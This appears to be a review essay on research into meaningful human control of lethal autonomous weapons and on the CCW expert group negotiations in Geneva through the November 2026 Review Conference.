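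Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published project on autonomous systems that had gone through all three kinds of investigation. One reason is secrecy, which prevents designers from showing outsiders the technology they are supposed to discuss. Defence procurement is also slow and ill-suited to repeated redesign. By the time a second round is due, the people who did the conceptual work may have moved to other jobs.

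It also matters whose values the designers start from. Riebe and colleagues took theirs mainly from diplomats and campaigners, and did not ask operators or people who live where such weapons might strike. To illustrate the problem, Boshuijzen-van Burken describes pistols that have a safety catch built into the trigger. The catch protects the user and bystanders by preventing accidental shots, but it also makes the pistol more dangerous for its target, because the user no longer has to switch off a separate catch before firing.

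Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed Dutch soldiers and civilians about autonomous weapons and identified values including trust, harm and human dignity. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that their scenario, a fast car approaching from behind a mountain range, would feel threatening to a veteran but remote to most other Dutch people. Verdiesen later proposed human oversight in place of meaningful human control. Engineers and soldiers understand control as the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and nobody has that ability once an autonomous weapon is on its way. This is a fair description of a weapon that cannot receive orders after launch, but Riebe and colleagues would not want engineers to build such a weapon.

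### Restraint or acceptance

People who want more of these weapons can use the same design method. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Umbrello (2019) uses it to guide their development and to promote "social acceptance of LAWs as a preferable future fact of war". In *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello (2021) combines control through military planning with control through design, and concludes that this makes "full" autonomy unproblematic. The dissertation also extends the method over a weapon's whole life, because software that keeps learning may stop reflecting the values its designers built into it.

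Boshuijzen-van Burken criticises Umbrello's earlier work for relying mainly on the values of military stakeholders and for reducing ethics to following the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Designers also make a moral choice when they decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer targets. Yet she, too, concludes that the method can win public support for autonomous weapons, provided designers choose the participants carefully and inclusively. The Australian government funded her research through a defence research centre.

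Riebe and colleagues write that limits on software should not rest on economic interests or military advantage, but most of their proposals would suit a defence ministry that wants autonomous weapons. The American directive already requires trained operators, realistic tests, easily understood screens and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also deliberately permits weapons that make targeting "decisions".

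A weapon that has to wait for a person's approval before each attack is no longer a LAWS in the usual sense. Requiring this approval would rule out munitions like the Harpy in their present form, and ship defences like Phalanx would need an exception. But the study puts the word "obligatory" in brackets in this recommendation. A ministry that adopted everything else would have a better-tested weapon with a clearer screen, and the weapon could still choose and attack its targets alone.

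## Later studies, positions on regulation, and the Geneva talks to 2026

In *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare*, Riebe, Gonsior, Reichert and Reuter (2025) analysed how 20 defence firms market human control over the autonomous systems they sell. They found three main narratives: autonomy as a military advantage, the role of people in future wars, and "human-machine teaming", in which soldiers and machines work as partners. They argue that the firms repeat and adapt these narratives in anticipation of international rules, and so influence what people expect human control to look like. They conclude that, without specifications and ways to verify them, nothing indicates that the control will be meaningful.

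Marketing is poor evidence of how weapons work, though it is good evidence of what firms want buyers and governments to believe. The phrase "human in the loop" in a brochure could describe an operator who studies each target for a minute or one who has ten seconds to veto. A specification could settle which, for instance by setting a minimum decision time. Verification is harder because a software update could remove the approval step from a drone without changing anything an inspector could see on the aircraft.

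### Gender, race and campaigners' tactics

Campaigners in Geneva have also tried to draw attention to bias in military technology. In *Die intersektionale Perspektive auf letale autonome Waffensysteme*, Gonsior (2024) examined how far the talks consider intersectionality, the idea that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism overlap. She analysed 51 UN documents and spoke with experts. Gender and race came up in the expert group but carried little weight compared with the technical and legal questions that dominate the talks.

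Non-governmental organisations still managed to introduce new topics by linking them to the legal and technical debates already under way. This probably worked because delegates could respond to a new topic without having instructions on it. For example, a delegate with no instructions on racism can still discuss whether a weapon's software recognises some groups of people less reliably than others, because that is a technical fault, and a legal problem if it leads to attacks on civilians.

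### Soft law and cyber weapons

*Is Soft Law the New Law?*, a workshop paper by Gonsior (2025), covers autonomy, artificial intelligence and cyber technologies together. Soft law consists of principles, declarations and codes that guide states without legally binding them, such as the eleven principles of 2019. Gonsior observes that it is becoming more important because regulation and arms control efforts have failed. She relates this trend to research in several disciplines, including political science work on norms and studies of human-machine interaction. One can accept her account of where regulation is heading and still prefer a treaty.

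*Difficult but Possible* (Gonsior, Pleil and Reuter, 2026) makes a more definite proposal, though for cyber weapons rather than autonomous ones. It draws on interviews with 14 experts about which lessons from chemical weapons control could apply to regulating cyber weapons. The paper suggests defining cyber weapons broadly and regulating the contexts in which people use them instead of the technology. It also calls for more attention to soft-law measures designed specifically for this field, such as a mechanism for attribution (establishing who carried out an attack).

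The idea does not transfer automatically to autonomous weapons. Attackers and the people who test a network's defences can use the same code, so a ban on the code would affect both. Image-recognition software also has civilian uses, but a loitering munition like the Harpy does not, and states could ban the munition itself. Still, the argument for meaningful human control has, since Article 36's early papers, included limits on context, meaning where, when and against what an army may use a weapon.

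### The researchers' own positions, and their link to Geneva

PEASEC's researchers have made fairly modest proposals on autonomous weapons. In 2020, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter favoured working definitions based on critical functions, which would let states discuss rules before agreeing on a final definition. In 2025, Riebe, Gonsior, Reichert and Reuter used specifications and verification as the test of whether control is meaningful. Neither position by itself commits them to supporting a ban or a treaty. The views in each publication belong to the people who signed it. Reuter co-wrote three of the works (the 2020 publication, the 2025 industry study and the 2026 cyber article), but this does not make their positions group policy.

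The publications study the Geneva talks, mainly through documents. The biographies of Riebe and Krichbaum (the name Gonsior now uses) on PEASEC's website do not mention that either attended sessions, briefed delegates or submitted working papers, though short academic profiles could easily leave out such activities.

### A draft without the word "meaningful"

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in the years after the 2019 principles, delegations discussed options ranging from a legally binding instrument to no new legal measures. The expert group held three sessions in 2021. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Both camps could accept this task, which let delegates draft parts of a document without deciding whether it would be binding.

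The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported this position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

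In the December 2025 version of its draft, the GGE on LAWS used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "judgement", the word the United States preferred, with "control", which it had objected to, and dropped "meaningful". The ICRC urged the group to adopt the complete draft with some additions, so that states could negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

### What the expert group deleted

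The group had until Friday, 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that US and Russian resistance might prevent any agreement, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group did adopt a report by consensus, but only after heavy cuts.

The Washington Post reconstructed the final day from three people with knowledge of the talks and from documents. Its findings reached other readers through news agencies, including IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and Tan (谭, 2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for China's state agency, Xinhua. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards:

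- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- consideration of ethics in their use
- human review, before a strike, of military targets that an AI system has identified

This happened in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers in the room. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Xinhua has an interest in making the United States look bad, but Austria publicly described the same thing the following week. According to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced important deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

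Much survived in the adopted text, which describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. It excludes systems for which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific targets and the timing. In another session that the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch explained that the description applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have themselves picked out, such as a particular formation. A munition sent to find and destroy any tanks in a valley therefore fits the description, because the machine determines which objects to hit, but one sent against three vehicles that scouts have located does not if the commander decides when it strikes.

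日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of the rest of the text. Under the text, states should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models. The text repeats the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In den Bosch added that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

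The text now used the phrase "control and human judgment" for the human role. Greece preferred the earlier wording. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. For a government that accepts it on those terms, the text adds little to what that government already considers itself obliged to do.

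### The case for a treaty and the case against

Russia set out its position a week after the expert group finished. It holds that existing international law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, and sees no convincing argument for preventive bans or limits. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harmful effects of war. Its delegate said that human control is important, but that each state should choose the forms and methods. Russia nevertheless wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

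In a paper of 4 November, which the Japanese report summarises, the United States favoured a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can lower the risk to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Soft law does have the advantage of speed, but that point is less persuasive alongside the American timetable, which allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version.

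States that want binding rules worry about what will happen before any are agreed. Austria argued that armies are adopting the technology so fast that there is no time left, and that without legal clarity each country will interpret the law in its own way. Another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the issues left over from September. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to settle those issues while negotiating a protocol. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts all others. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the expert group but was left out of the final text.

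By the middle of the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote points the same way as the campaign's count, but the two numbers measure different things because support for "an instrument" is not quite support for a treaty.

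### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one, nor any rules of procedure. They had several competing plans for the expert group's next mandate:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
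| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report for the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and describes how the wording changed through the last night. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the operative parts. On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption was then dropped, and at about two on Saturday morning the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate,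 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The final document does not name the states that objected. But Løvold's account matches what Russia had said openly in September, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

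Under the official final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11), the expert group is to write an instrument that specifies how the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so one state can block that recommendation. Its next session begins on 1 March 2027.

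The decision is a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The conference endorsed the elements agreed in September, and the group now has two years to turn them into a document. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, and Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people must look for a treaty elsewhere.

A protocol to the convention binds only the states that join it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention itself. Russia and the United States could therefore have let the others write a protocol and stayed out. They probably resisted because they expected that even a treaty they had not joined would put pressure on them, through allies that had joined and through the standard it set for everyone else's conduct.

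### The 2020 diagnosis six years later

Riebe and colleagues found in 2020 that states rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" while accepting many of the requirements behind it. The expert group's work from 2024 to 2026 largely supports this finding. Delegates stopped arguing over "meaningful" and agreed on limits to area, duration and targets, on a way to switch weapons off, and on human responsibility. They also listed identification alongside selection and engagement, which matches Riebe and colleagues' view that identifying a target is a critical function in its own right, though nothing suggests that the delegates took this from the article.

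The diagnosis fits less well for predictability and reliability, where the study seemed well supported. These were among the values that speakers mentioned most in 2018, yet the United States and Russia had removed the requirements for them, so speakers' praise for a quality did not mean their states would accept a duty to provide it. The American case is especially puzzling because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. The United States may have objected only to putting them in an international text, or it may be about to abandon them at home, since President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The administration had not published the new version as of late September.

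Ethics was the most common frame in the study's count, but the provision on ethical considerations was also deleted, and humanitarian law became the basis of the whole text. This supports the suspicion that much of what the study coded as ethics was legal language. Bias, presented as a technical problem with data and models, fared better. Gonsior had described campaigners presenting it that way.

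By November the main dispute was over whether states would be legally bound, and a better definition of human control would not have resolved it. Russia, for example, calls human control important but wants each government to decide for itself what it involves, so a delegate who mentions human control does not necessarily support a common standard.

The remaining test, from the 2025 study, is specifications and verification. The September text partly provides specifications, though mostly in general terms. On verification, Turkey recorded its understanding that the report does not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Without access to the software, outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a weapon really waits for its operator.
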